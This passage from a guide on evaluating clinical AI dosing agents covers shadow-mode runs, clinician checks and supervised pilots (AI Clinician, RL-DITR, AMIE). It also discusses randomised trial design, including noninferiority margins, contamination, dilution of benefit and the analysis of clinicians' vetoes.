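A treatment agent has no such simple score, because nobody knows the right dose for each patient. But the same kinds of fault would affect it, and the team can look for them directly by checking how often each measurement is missing, out of date or in the wrong unit. Delay includes both the time the software takes to respond and the age of the readings it uses, so a recommendation that appears within a second is still late if it relies on a blood pressure reading from an hour ago.

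A silent run also measures how often the agent makes dangerous recommendations for current patients, using the same hazard definitions as the count on past records. Because nobody acts on the hidden advice, an agent that wrongly recommends a large dose at two o'clock may repeat the error every hour until the patient's condition changes, and one mistake is then counted many times. The team should therefore report separate episodes as well as single recommendations.

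Some faults are so rare that they may not appear during silent running. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) calls for researchers to test a system on deliberately difficult inputs and check its performance across patient groups before live use. For a dosing agent, the team could create test records with a wrong body weight or readings from a disconnected blood-pressure line and see what the agent recommends.

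### What stays hidden until someone acts

Shadow mode cannot show whether patients would do better with the agent, because they receive their doctors' treatment. *AI as an intervention* (2025) suggests measuring an early outcome that is linked to the one of interest. This suits a predictive model better than one that recommends treatment, because the early outcome also depends on the treatment the doctors gave. If the doctors give a dose of 0.12 when the agent recommended 0.20, the patient's next blood pressure results from the 0.12.

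Shadow mode also tests the agent only on conditions that arise under the doctors' treatment. Once patients start receiving the agent's doses, they may develop conditions that never arose in shadow mode, such as fluid overload after a day of slightly high doses. A good silent run is therefore weaker evidence for an agent that makes a long series of decisions than for one that makes a single decision.

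The team also cannot learn from a silent run how advice will affect the doctors. An NHS study of chest X-ray software, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026), hid the output from clinicians. This eliminated the risk of automation bias during the evaluation, but it also meant the study could not measure that bias. The findings were still useful for choosing the software's settings and preparing its safety documents.

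### The AI Clinician in two London hospital trusts

The AI Clinician's developers planned two hospital studies, XP1 and XP2. Imperial College London's registry entry for XP1, *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, describes a shadow-mode study in which senior intensive-care doctors evaluate the agent. For each case, the doctor enters a fluid rate and a vasopressor dose, sees the agent's doses, and then enters both again. The doctor also rates the agent's doses on a five-step scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high".

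According to the entry for the second study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, the evaluators in the first study were off duty and saw patients' data in batches, with identities removed. The advice therefore could not affect the patients' care, but the evaluators also could not examine the patients and were not responsible for the result. In XP2, the agent was to run in real time on dedicated computers at the bedside.

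| | XP1 (NCT05287477) | XP2 (NCT05748301) |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the output | Off-duty intensive-care doctors | Intensive-care doctors at the bedside |
| Whether it can affect treatment | No | Yes, if a doctor changes a prescription |
| Patients | Adults with likely or confirmed sepsis, in intensive care for over 24 hours | Adults within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis |
| Planned participants | 15 | 64, doctors and patients together |
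| Main clinical measures | Evaluators' doses before and after advice, rating of the agent's doses | Rating of the agent's doses, whether the doctor would change the prescription, whether the doctor would intervene |
| Main technical measures | Missing data, delays, freezes | The same, plus server failures and how often doctors used the system |

Both studies excluded patients who were not to receive full active care, so dying patients do not complicate the count of hazards as they did in past records. Neither entry defines a dangerous dose. In XP1, "certainly too high" comes closest, but it measures disagreement rather than danger. XP2 improves on this by asking doctors whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give the dose, much as the Imperial simulation did.

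XP1 was also too small to estimate the rate of dangerous advice well. If all 15 participants were patients who stayed for 13 four-hour blocks, the agent would make about 195 recommendations. At the 2% rate found in past records, about 4 would be dangerous, and the 95% confidence interval for the rate would be roughly 0.6% to 5%. The true uncertainty would be larger, because recommendations for the same patient tend to be similar. A study of this size is better suited to finding faults in the data feed.

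XP2 is registered as observational, yet according to its entry, doctors must say whether they will change their prescription because of the advice, so the agent could influence real treatment. The entry also mentions the delay after someone triggers the system, so doctors may have had to request each recommendation. If so, a failure to treat would go unnoticed whenever nobody asked. Sensibly, doctors could report faults on a form separate from the agent's software, so they could still report them if the agent's server failed.

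A recent copy of the registry lists XP1's status as unknown, although older copies show it as recruiting. Imperial College London planned to run XP2 from February to June 2023 and last updated its record on the planned starting date. XP2's status is also unknown, and other copies still list it as not yet recruiting. XP2's entry describes XP1 in the past tense, so at least part of XP1 probably took place. The team does not appear to have published results from either study, so more than three years after XP2's planned end, there is no public evidence of how often the AI Clinician gives dangerous advice on live patients.

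### The insulin agent's path to 16 patients

Wang and colleagues trained RL-DITR, an insulin-dosing agent, on the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes in Shanghai. One part of the system predicts a patient's glucose and serves as a simulator. The other part learns doses by trial and error in that simulator, with a second training target that favours doses close to those doctors had given. This second target was a useful precaution because the simulator's predictions were off by an average of 2.1 mmol/L on held-out records from the same source.

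The team first tested the agent on 226 insulin doses for 40 past patients. Fifteen physicians recommended doses for the same patients. A panel of three endocrinologists set the reference doses without knowing which doses came from the agent. The agent's doses differed from the panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for intermediate physicians and 0.95 for senior physicians.

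At another hospital, the panel compared the agent's plans for 40 cases with the treatment the patients had received. The experts preferred the agent's plan 64.2% of the time, and 65.8% when they repeated the review at least two weeks later. This kind of blinded review can expose errors that experts recognise, but it favours agents that agree with experts. An agent trained partly to imitate doctors will tend to do well whether or not patients benefit when it departs from what doctors would do.

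In May 2022, three endocrinologists began reviewing the agent's plans at the bedside, starting with 40 consecutive plans for 20 patients. Patients received the plans that the doctors adopted. After working with the agent for more than two weeks, the doctors repeated the review and adopted 77.5% of the plans, clearly more than the first time. Wang and colleagues interpret this as growing trust, but it could also mean that the doctors had become less careful.

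None of the stages the team describes was a silent run, so the first faults in the live data would have reached a doctor who was deciding on treatment and might not have noticed them.

#### How the physicians checked the doses

The 16-patient study ran from June to October 2022 on an endocrinology ward. It enrolled adults up to age 75 with poor long-term glucose control and excluded patients with diabetic emergencies or scheduled surgery. Treatment started from each participant's existing insulin treatment, and after the first cycle of doses, the agent recommended adjustments for up to five days.

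The agent's recommendations appeared on the hospital's usual insulin-prescribing screen, where the doctor could choose "adopt" or "reject". The physician in charge confirmed the insulin doses twice a day. Physicians adopted 90.2% of the recommendations.

This is close to a full clinician check, though a physician who confirms doses twice a day may be approving several injections at once. A rejection also does not show whether the physician thought the dose was dangerous or only disagreed with it. A physician who thought a dose slightly too low used the same button as one who feared it would cause severe hypoglycaemia, a dangerous fall in blood glucose.

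Staff measured glucose from a finger prick seven times a day, from before breakfast to bedtime. Patients also wore a sensor that measured it continuously, but its alarms were off and doctors did not use its readings to guide treatment. This made the sensor a useful independent measure of the results, but it also meant that no alarm would sound if a patient's glucose fell too low overnight, when no finger-prick readings were scheduled. A low-glucose alarm would have protected patients and changed very little of what the study measured.

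#### Why the fall in glucose does not show that the agent caused it

Mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last 24. According to the sensor, the share of time that patients spent between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, while the share below 3.9 was 1.2% at the start and 1.3% at the end. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, which the team defined as a reading below 2.2 mmol/L or an episode in which the patient needed help. (Sixteen patients are too few to exclude a risk that most doctors would consider serious.)

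These are good results for the patients, but every patient received the agent's advice, so the study cannot show what would have happened without it. The effect of the agent is a difference between two changes:

effect of the agent = fall in glucose with the agent − fall in glucose without it

The study measured only the first of these, at 2.5 mmol/L. The second was probably large. These patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control, and doctors would have adjusted their insulin anyway. They also ate standard meals at regular times. Patients tend to enter hospital when their glucose is unusually high, and such readings tend to be followed by lower ones even if treatment stays the same.

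The study did not compare the agent with ordinary care, but the team's planning gives a rough figure for that comparison. To decide how many patients to enrol, Wang and colleagues estimated from published studies and earlier patients at the hospital that mean glucose would start at 11 mmol/L and fall by 2.5 when clinicians adjusted the insulin. The fall with the agent was also 2.5, about what the team expected from doctors working alone. The small P value (below 0.01) is not evidence that the agent did better than doctors, because it comes from a test of only whether glucose fell.

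If the agent really performs as well as endocrinologists at a teaching hospital, it could still help on wards that have none. But the earlier patients may have differed from these 16, and physicians on this ward rejected about one recommendation in ten. To find out whether the agent performs that well, the team needed patients treated at the same time without it, and the later randomised trial included them.

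### A language-model agent under live supervision

Patients have also used language models under supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a system that Google built on its Gemini models. One hundred adults with urgent-care appointments at a Boston primary-care clinic chatted by text with AMIE up to five days before their visit. AMIE asked about their symptoms, gave them a list of possible diagnoses and, if asked, suggested next steps to discuss with the clinician. The clinician received the transcript and a summary.

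AMIE also wrote a full management plan for each patient, covering tests, treatment and follow-up, but neither the patient nor the clinician saw it. The study thus used AMIE's conversations live and ran its plans in shadow mode. This is a cautious way to introduce an agent, because a team can expose patients to the less risky output while evaluating the rest in private.

#### Stopping arrangements

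A physician watched every conversation in real time by screen-sharing, out of the patient's sight. The researchers had trained these supervisors to interrupt in any of four situations:

- immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else
- significant distress caused by the interaction with the AI
- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement
- a request from the patient to end the session

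Afterwards, the supervisor spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. Recruitment paused after ten patients, as planned, until staff had reviewed all the data, including the transcripts, to check that the supervision was working. They then continued without changing the protocol.

Supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations, but they stepped in three times. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The first two interventions concerned safety, and a count of stops would miss them, so a treatment trial should log small corrections as well as vetoes.

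The count of zero stops also depends on both the agent and its supervisors, since a danger that a supervisor missed would not have been counted. Each supervisor had one conversation to watch and no other patient to treat, which few hospitals could afford in routine use. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded mental-health complaints and known pregnancies.

#### The hidden management plans

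Three physicians rated the plans for each case without being told whether AMIE or the patient's clinician had written them. Their ratings of AMIE's and the clinicians' plans did not differ significantly for safety or appropriateness, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. With 98 patients in the analysis, the study could have missed a real difference in safety. The clinicians had also received AMIE's list of diagnoses before the visit, so their plans were not fully independent of AMIE.

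Other teams have given hospital doctors advice from language models. Clinical Trials Arena reports a trial in two San Diego emergency departments in which 66 physicians received recommendations meant to help them follow a sepsis protocol. Seoul National University Hospital's *Generative AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support for Medical Intensive Care Unit Physicians* describes a completed pilot in which physicians worked with a generative AI system in some periods and without it in others. Neither study tested a dosing agent like the AI Clinician.

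### When to move to the next stage

DECIDE-AI, the reporting checklist for early clinical trials, covers what researchers should report about first live use, but it sets no threshold for moving to the next stage. *Beyond Time Saved* (2026) lists the features of the studies it was designed for, including changes to the product during deployment, a workflow shared by humans and AI, and the need for safety monitoring. A team can turn these into criteria for its own agent if it sets them before each stage begins. Nobody has established which criteria work best, but the following would be a reasonable start.

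| Step | What the team should have shown | What should send it back |
|---|---|---|
| From past records to shadow mode | Acceptable hazard counts on recent records from the trial hospital, and blocking rules that work | Reviewers find a dangerous pattern that no rule covers |
| From shadow mode to the first patients | Reliable data at all hours, dangerous advice below a fixed ceiling, clinicians tested on simulated cases | The data feed changes, or the team retrains the agent |
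| From the first patients to the full bedside study | A planned pause in which independent clinicians review every recommendation and response | Dangerous advice reaches a patient and the team cannot explain why the check failed |
| From the bedside study to a randomised trial | Clinicians respond in time, day and night, and the advice changes treatment often enough to matter | The agent or the check still needs substantial changes |

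The highest acceptable rate of dangerous recommendations in shadow mode depends on how reliably clinicians catch them. A cautious team would plan for a catch rate of 75%, the lower end of the confidence interval in the Imperial simulation. A quarter of the dangerous recommendations would then get through, so if the team will accept at most 2 of these per 1,000 recommendations, the agent can make dangerous recommendations no more than 0.8% of the time. At the AI Clinician's rate of 2% on past records, 5 per 1,000 would get through, which exceeds the team's limit.

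The team should apply the ceiling to the upper confidence limit, since a low estimate from a short run may be luck. Five dangerous recommendations in 1,500 would just pass, with an estimated rate of 0.33% and an upper limit of 0.78%. This calculation treats every recommendation as independent, so a real team would need more than 1,500, from many patients.

If a dosing agent's software changes during testing, the team should return the new version to shadow mode and report its results separately, because even a small update can change which patients receive dangerous advice. Halfway through the AMIE study, Brodeur and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. They expected little loss of performance, and the risk was probably tolerable for a supervised conversation. But each version was used in only about half of the 100 conversations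 that ran without a stop.

Before a randomised trial, the team also needs to know how often the agent changes treatment. It should measure this by the share of recommendations that the clinician carried out even though they differed from the clinician's recorded plan, rather than by the adoption rate. If that share is 5%, almost every patient in both groups of the trial will receive ordinary care, and the team should improve the agent or choose another decision for it to advise on before enrolling anyone.

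## Randomised trials: what to compare and whom to randomise

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to treatment with or without the agent. This gives it a control group treated over the same period, which the 16-patient insulin study lacked. The team must decide what the control group receives and whether to randomise individual patients, doctors or whole wards. These choices matter more than in a drug trial because clinicians can refuse the agent's recommendations, and many of those recommendations match what they would have done anyway.

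### An insulin trial in three hospitals

The closest example so far is an insulin-dosing trial by Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*. They enrolled 149 adults with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes on the endocrinology wards of three Shanghai hospitals. The agent, iNCDSS, is a machine-learning system built from hospital records.

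One of the three hospitals had also run the 16-patient study, but the trial was not a follow-up to it. The trial began enrolling in October 2021, eight months before the 16-patient study started, and Ying and colleagues cite a different feasibility study as the one that preceded it. They also do not describe iNCDSS as a reinforcement-learning system. The trial is good evidence about a similar agent used in a similar way, but it does not confirm Wang and colleagues' results.

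Every patient first spent a day on an insulin regimen that endocrinologists had chosen. The trial then ran for five days. In one group, the agent read each patient's record and calculated doses for the next 24 hours, and physicians reviewed and confirmed them on their morning rounds. In the other group, three senior endocrinologists, each with more than ten years' experience, set the doses. Patients did not know which group they were in. They all wore a glucose sensor, but neither they nor their doctors used its readings to guide treatment.

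The main outcome was time in range, the share of time that sensor glucose was between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L. It averaged 76.4% with the agent and 73.6% with the senior physicians. After adjustment for hospital and earlier glucose control, the difference was 2.7 percentage points in the agent's favour (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). No patient in either group had severe hypoglycaemia. The agent's group had 75 patients, so its true risk over five days could still be as high as about 4%.

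### What noninferiority means

Ying and colleagues designed the trial to test whether the agent was noninferior to the senior physicians, meaning no worse than them by more than a margin fixed in advance. They set the margin at 6 points of time in range, or about 86 minutes a day. The test is:

difference = time in range with the agent − time in range with senior physicians

noninferior if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above −6

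The lower end of the interval was −2.7 percentage points, so the agent met the margin. The result is compatible with the agent reducing patients' time in range by 39 minutes a day or increasing it by almost two hours. It does not show that the agent is better, because the interval includes zero. The paper's P value of 0.33 comes from a test of whether the groups differ at all, so it does not show whether the agent met the margin.

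A trial that fails to demonstrate noninferiority has not shown that the new method is worse. Medical Xpress (2024) reports such a trial of AI-assisted decisions about which patients to send for angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Doctors made 27 correct referrals out of 36 without the AI and 34 out of 49 with it. A simple calculation from these referrals alone gives an interval from about 25 percentage points worse with AI to 14 points better, so the AI could have made referrals either less or more accurate.

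The insulin trial could easily have ended the same way. Its planners expected the standard deviation of time in range to be 12 points, but it was between 16 and 17. With that much variation, an agent exactly as good as the physicians would have met the margin only about 60% of the time.

The margin needs a clinical justification because it sets how much worse the agent can be and still pass. Ying and colleagues cite earlier studies for the expected average and spread of time in range, but do not explain why a loss of 6 points would be acceptable. The choice is harder for an outcome such as death. A margin of 2 points in septic shock would mean accepting up to 20 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, which few people would agree to unless the agent had some other large advantage.

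Noninferiority is a reasonable aim when there is such an advantage, for example if the agent saves specialists' time or provides their expertise where there are no specialists. Ten physicians who used iNCDSS rated it 4.2 out of 5 for saving time, but the paper reports no measurement of the time saved. The potential gain is larger on wards without endocrinologists. MedPath's *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Insulin System in Type 2 Diabetes in General Wards* lists a trial planned by one of the same hospitals, with 140 patients on general wards. The doctors checking the doses there may know less about insulin, so both the checking and the patients will be different in that trial.

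A noninferiority trial is also a weaker test when the agent was trained on doctors' decisions, because the trial is easier to pass the more alike the two groups' treatment is. An agent that reproduced the physicians' doses exactly would be noninferior however good or bad those doses were. Ying and colleagues do not report how often the agent's dose differed from the dose a physician would have chosen. Patients in the agent's group received less insulin (a median of 27.2 units a day against 30.2), but the difference was no longer significant after adjustment for starting doses. If physicians had recorded their own dose before seeing the agent's, the trial could have shown how much the agent changed treatment.

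### Adopting 752 of 760 recommendations

Physicians adopted 752 of the agent's 760 recommendations (98.9%), so the joint policy in this trial was almost identical to the agent's own. The result is therefore close to a measurement of how the agent performs by itself, which is unusual for a trial with a clinician check. The result applies only to patients like these, whom specialists had selected and already started on a suitable regimen.

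The same figure means that the trial provides very little evidence about the check. The paper does not report why physicians declined the other eight recommendations, or how many of the 760 were dangerous. If the agent never gave dangerous advice, physicians had nothing to catch. If it gave some and physicians approved it without noticing, the adoption rate would be the same, and patients might have escaped harm by luck or because a nurse gave them sugar in time.

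Even in the best case, where exactly eight recommendations were dangerous and physicians refused all of them, the evidence would be weak, because the 95% confidence interval for the estimated catch rate of 100% would extend down to about 63%. A small study listed on Syfrah, a site that republishes trial registrations, would test doctors more directly. It would give four senior and four junior doctors deliberately faulty advice about past patients from Zhongshan Hospital, one of the three hospitals in the trial.

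In the Imperial simulation, by contrast, physicians stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. This may be because insulin doses change by small steps from one day to the next, while the simulated sepsis patients were new to the physicians and a third of the advice was unsafe. The insulin physicians may also have been less careful. The insulin trial's data can't show whether they accepted recommendations because the advice was good or because they didn't check it closely.

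### An earlier trial in young people

*Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system* (Nimri, Battelino and colleagues, 2020) tested software that adjusts insulin pump settings. The trial randomised 108 people aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes to receive settings based on either the software's recommendations or those of physicians at specialist diabetes centres. Participants received new settings remotely every three weeks for six months.

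Time in range was 50.2% with the software and 51.6% with the physicians, which met the trial's criterion for noninferiority. A simple calculation from these averages gives a 95% interval for the difference, from about 5.6 points worse with the software to 2.8 points better. The P value for noninferiority depends on the distance between the result and the margin, so a wide margin can make it very small even when the two groups are not nearly equal. The reported value was below one in ten million, which with these data means the margin was probably a good deal wider than the 6 points in the Shanghai trial.

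The physicians' group had three severe events, two of severe hypoglycaemia and one of ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood), and the software's group had none. If three different patients were affected, chance alone would produce a split this uneven about a quarter of the time. The NextDREAM Consortium's *Nature Medicine publishes results reporting equal clinical outcome* (2020) reports that HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over recent months, fell by 0.32 percentage points with the software and 0.19 with the physicians. Only the software group's fall was statistically significant, but the test compared each group with its own starting point, so this does not show that the software did better than the physicians.

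The software is at best a partial example of a learned treatment agent. Stuart Weinzimer, one of the investigators, said in Healio's *AI-based decision support tool optimizes insulin use for youths* (2020) that it analyses patterns much as a doctor would, using expert knowledge and recommendations and clinical study data. The trial's main advantage over the Shanghai one, which lasted five days on a ward with standard meals, is that it ran for six months, long enough for patients to live at home, skip meals and fall ill. The registration, reproduced in Trials.co's *Evaluation of the Dreamed Advisor Pro for Automated Insulin Pump Setting Adjustments*, lists two useful outcomes that other teams could copy: the number of times physicians overrode the software and the time they needed to make their own recommendations.

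Randomised evidence on insulin agents is still sparse. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched the literature up to July 2026 and found seven eligible trials, including the Shanghai trial. They did not pool the results because the systems ranged from dose advisers to self-adjusting pumps. They report no increase in severe hypoglycaemia or other serious events, but one trial had only six participants, and such events will rarely occur in small, short trials.

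### What the control group should receive

An agent with a clinician check adds both a recommendation and a clinician's review of the patient at set times. The reviews may help even if the recommendations are useless. A doctor who opens the chart every hour to check a vasopressor recommendation may notice that the patient is bleeding. Unless clinicians review control patients on the same schedule, the estimated effect of the agent will include any benefit of the extra reviews, which a timer could also have prompted.

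Control patients should therefore have the same extra reviews. At each decision point, the clinician looks at the same readings and records a plan, but receives no recommendation. The software should run in shadow mode for these patients, so that the team knows when its recommendation would have differed from the clinician's plan. Both groups also need the same information. ISRCTN, a trial registry, lists an insulin trial in which physicians can adopt or override each dose an algorithm suggests. The algorithm and the endocrinologists who set doses for the control group both use readings from a glucose sensor. If only the algorithm had the readings, a good result might show only that sensors are useful.

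The drawback of the extra reviews is that the control group receives better care than patients ordinarily get. The trial measures what the agent's advice adds to frequent review, and that benefit may be small even if the reviews and advice together would help an understaffed ward. A hospital deciding whether to buy the whole package would want a comparison with ordinary care. Researchers could make both comparisons by adding a third group that receives ordinary care, but they would need many more patients. In a two-group trial of whether the agent's recommendations are good, it is better to include the extra reviews.

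A trial could directly measure what the clinician check contributes by comparing the agent with and without it, but this would be unethical for most agents at this stage. According to Syfrah, a later trial of the pump software was designed to send recommendations straight to patients unless their glucose data met safety criteria that required a physician's review. However, it compared the software with standard care rather than with the same software under a physician's review, and Decentrialz's *The Advisor Pro Direct Study* lists the trial as terminated.

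### Patients, clinicians, wards or single decisions

A trial team can randomise at several levels.

| Unit | Advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Most information per patient, and groups that are easy to balance | Doctors may use what they learn from the agent on control patients |
| Clinician | Each doctor works in only one way | Patients of the same doctor resemble each other, and doctors know their group when they recruit |
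| Ward or hospital | Suits agents that change how a whole team works | Few units, so the trial needs many more patients |
| Single decision | Each patient provides several comparisons | Effects of one decision carry over into the next |

#### Contamination

Contamination occurs when control patients receive some of the treatment under test. A doctor who sees the agent recommend early vasopressin for ten patients may start giving it early to everyone. If a fifth of control patients are treated as the agent would have advised, a true benefit of 5 points will appear as 4, and the trial will need about 56% more patients to detect it. Contamination is more dangerous in a noninferiority trial because it makes the groups look alike, so a bad agent is more likely to pass.

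Ying and colleagues randomised patients. Three senior physicians set the control doses, and ten physicians who used the agent filled in a questionnaire about it. If the two groups of physicians didn't overlap, contamination was probably slight, but the trial then compared different doctors as well as different ways of choosing a dose.

#### Randomising clinicians

Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, randomised clinicians rather than patients to avoid contamination. Their system shows doctors a patient's estimated chance of remission from depression with each of several antidepressants or combinations of them, along with advice from treatment guidelines. Doctors were free to choose any treatment. The control group was well designed because its doctors received training on the same guidelines and the results of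 the same patient questionnaires, so the trial did not simply compare attentive care with neglect.

Among the patients analysed, 12 of 42 in the active group and none of 19 in the control group reached remission (P = 0.01). The main problem with randomising clinicians is that knowing their group can affect recruitment. In this trial, the clinicians knew their group before they recruited anyone, and those with the new system recruited 53 patients, against 21 for the others. Benrimoh and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians in the active group may have been more motivated, which could also have improved the care they gave. The two groups of clinicians may also have chosen different kinds of patients, although the patients' measured characteristics were similar. A team can reduce this risk by having someone who does not know the clinicians' groups identify and enrol the patients.

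The result is also fragile. The trial stopped early for lack of funds, and Benrimoh and colleagues would have expected about 10% of control patients to reach remission. Two remissions among the 19 control patients would have raised the P value from 0.01 to about 0.19. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the learned part of the system from that of the guideline advice. About two thirds of clinicians in the active group opened the AI's predictions at the first visit and almost none did later, as the design intended, while most kept using the guideline advice.

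Patients of one doctor, or on one ward, tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the required number of patients by:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per doctor or ward, and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between doctors or wards. In AID-ME, each recruiting clinician had only two or three patients, so the correction is small. With 50 patients per ward and a ρ of 0.02, it is 1.98, and the trial needs almost twice as many patients.

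#### Randomising wards

Contamination would have to reach about 29% of control patients before a trial needed as many extra patients as that doubling requires. If a team expects less, randomising patients is more efficient for a superiority trial. Randomising wards makes more sense when the agent changes work that a whole team shares, such as nurses adjusting infusions according to its recommendations. A trial with four wards can still give a badly misleading result if one of them happens to have a better doctor. Each hospital can serve as its own control if it switches between the two methods, as hospitals did every month in the VASSPR trial of vasopressin. For an agent, that works only if doctors can stop applying what they learned from it in the previous month.

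#### Randomising single decisions

A team could instead randomise each decision, so that a patient might get the agent's insulin dose on Monday and the physician's on Tuesday. This is efficient if the effect of each decision ends before the next one. But long-acting insulin is still working the following day, so Tuesday's glucose partly reflects Monday's dose. Survival is even less suitable as an outcome, because nobody can attribute a death to one of the 60 decisions that preceded it.

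A more basic problem with randomising each decision is that a patient whose treatment switches at random receives neither the agent's policy nor the doctors'. In the earlier invented example, giving treatment A or treatment B twice worked well, but switching halfway killed many patients. Randomising each decision would cause such switches by design.

Randomising once, at the first disagreement, avoids most of this. The clinician records a plan, and the software compares it with the agent's recommendation. The patient enters the trial the first time the two differ and then stays in the assigned group. For a binary action such as starting vasopressin, there may be only one decision per patient, in which case randomising the decision amounts to randomising the patient.

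### How agreement and refusal dilute a benefit

If a trial includes patients for whom the agent and the doctor agree, most of its comparisons may be between identical treatments. The example below uses invented figures to show how large this problem can be.

Suppose that 30% of patients die under ordinary care. Where the agent changes treatment, mortality falls by 5 points, to 25%. The agent disagrees with the clinician's plan in 30% of patients, and clinicians accept 70% of those recommendations. The trial should have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number needed in each group is approximately:

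n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the mortality rates in the two groups, and 7.85 follows from the chosen power and significance level.

If the trial randomises everyone, the agent changes treatment for 0.30 × 0.70 = 21% of its group. The average benefit across the group is then 0.21 × 5 = 1.05 points, so the trial has to distinguish 30% from 28.95%. Randomising only patients for whom the agent and clinician disagree raises the benefit to 0.70 × 5 = 3.5 points. If patients can also enter only after the clinician has passed the agent's recommendation, the benefit is the full 5 points.

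| Patients randomised | Mortality in the two groups | Needed per group | Patients to screen in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30% and 28.95% | about 29,600 | about 59,200 |
| Only disagreements | 30% and 26.5% | about 2,600 | about 17,300 |
| Only disagreements that the checker has passed | 30% and 25% | about 1,250 | about 11,900 |

Randomising everyone would take about 15 times as many patients as VASSPR enrolled, because the required sample grows with the square of the dilution. For example, halving the average benefit roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

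The illustration assumes that mortality and the agent's benefit are the same in every kind of patient, which is unlikely. Doctors and agents may disagree most about the sickest patients, and clinicians may accept the recommendations that matter least. The rate of disagreement also varies between agents. The OVISS agent disagreed with doctors about 56% of patients. At that rate, and with the same rate of acceptance as in the illustration, a trial of all patients would need about 8,400 per group, but clinicians might well refuse more of its recommendations.

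Dilution is worse in a noninferiority trial because it can hide harm. If the agent in the example instead raised mortality by 5 points wherever clinicians followed it, mortality over the whole group would rise by only 1.05 points, and the agent would meet a noninferiority margin of 2 points in a large enough trial. Unless the agent changes treatment in most patients, a team should therefore either avoid a noninferiority design in all patients or set the margin for the patients whose treatment it changes.

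#### What the smallest design gives up

When the clinician checks recommendations before randomisation, patients whose recommendation is vetoed are not randomised. The others are randomly assigned to the agent's option or the clinician's recorded plan. Both groups get the same extra attention from the review. This design is also easier to defend ethically, because a clinician has judged the agent's option safe for each patient before that patient can be assigned to it.

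By then the clinician has seen the advice even for control patients, and may shift their decisions towards it, as physicians in the Imperial simulation did. The protocol therefore has to keep control patients on the recorded plan unless their condition changes. If treatment involves later decisions, clinicians will veto some of the later recommendations, and the full 5-point difference will shrink again.

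The trial then measures the effect of following recommendations that differ from the clinician's plan but that the clinician considers safe. It does not test vetoed advice, so it cannot show whether the vetoes protected patients or deprived them of better treatment. It also does not measure effects on patients outside the randomised group, such as those for whom agent and clinician agreed. These patients might still be affected if the agent's presence made doctors less attentive. A hospital could estimate the total benefit as 21% of 5 percentage points, or roughly one life per 95 patients, but only if its clinicians accepted and refused advice as those in the trial did.

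This is probably still the best of the three designs for a first randomised trial. A group of hospitals could recruit 2,500 patients but not 59,200, and there is little reason to introduce an agent whose accepted recommendations do not help. The team should record what happens to every patient it screens, including those whose recommendations are vetoed, and state clearly that the randomised result does not cover patients with vetoed recommendations.

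### Analysing the vetoes

When clinicians check recommendations after randomisation, the main analysis should compare patients by assigned group, whatever treatment they received. A patient in the agent's group still counts in that group even if the clinician vetoed every recommendation. Ying and colleagues used this approach, called intention-to-treat analysis. It measures the effect of giving clinicians the agent, vetoes included, which is the effect a hospital would obtain.

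Comparing patients whose recommendations clinicians accepted with those whose recommendations they vetoed is misleading, because the vetoed patients may have been more ill to begin with. In an example, again with invented numbers, the agent has no effect and 30% of patients die in both trial groups. In the agent's group of 1,000, clinicians veto the recommendations for 200 patients who look very ill, of whom 100 die. Of the other 800, 200 die. The death rate is therefore 25% where clinicians accepted the recommendations and 50% where they vetoed them, even though the agent has no effect.

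Mortality is 50% after a veto and 25% after acceptance only because clinicians recognised the patients who were most likely to die and vetoed the agent's recommendations for them. Comparing the accepted cases with the whole control group is also misleading. Mortality is then 25% against 30%, so an agent that has no effect appears to lower mortality by 5 percentage points, because the control group still contains its very ill patients and the accepted group does not. Adjusting for recorded severity may help a little, but clinicians often veto because of something that is not in the record.

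There is a sounder way to estimate the effect in patients whose treatment changed. The team divides the difference between the assigned groups by the share of patients whose treatment the agent altered:

effect where treatment changed = difference between groups / share changed

In the dilution example, this is 1.05 / 0.21 = 5 points. The calculation keeps the protection of randomisation but assumes that the agent affects patients only by changing their treatment. If the agent also prompts extra reviews that control patients do not get, the formula attributes any benefit from those reviews to the changed treatments. The calculation also does not reduce the number of patients needed, because dividing the confidence interval by 0.21 makes it almost five times as wide.

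The share of decisions changed must be calculated from clinicians' recorded plans, not from the adoption rate. If a clinician formally vetoes a recommendation but moves the dose part of the way towards the agent's, that counts as a change, even if it is small.

Separating vetoes for danger from disagreement can also make the trial smaller. If the protocol asks clinicians to carry out safe recommendations they would not have chosen themselves, and acceptance rises from 70% to 90%, the trial that randomises everyone needs about 17,800 patients per group instead of 29,600. The team should report both kinds of refusal by hospital and by month. Vetoes for danger could fall because the agent has improved, the patients have changed or clinicians have stopped checking, and the only way to distinguish these is an independent review of a sample of recommendations.

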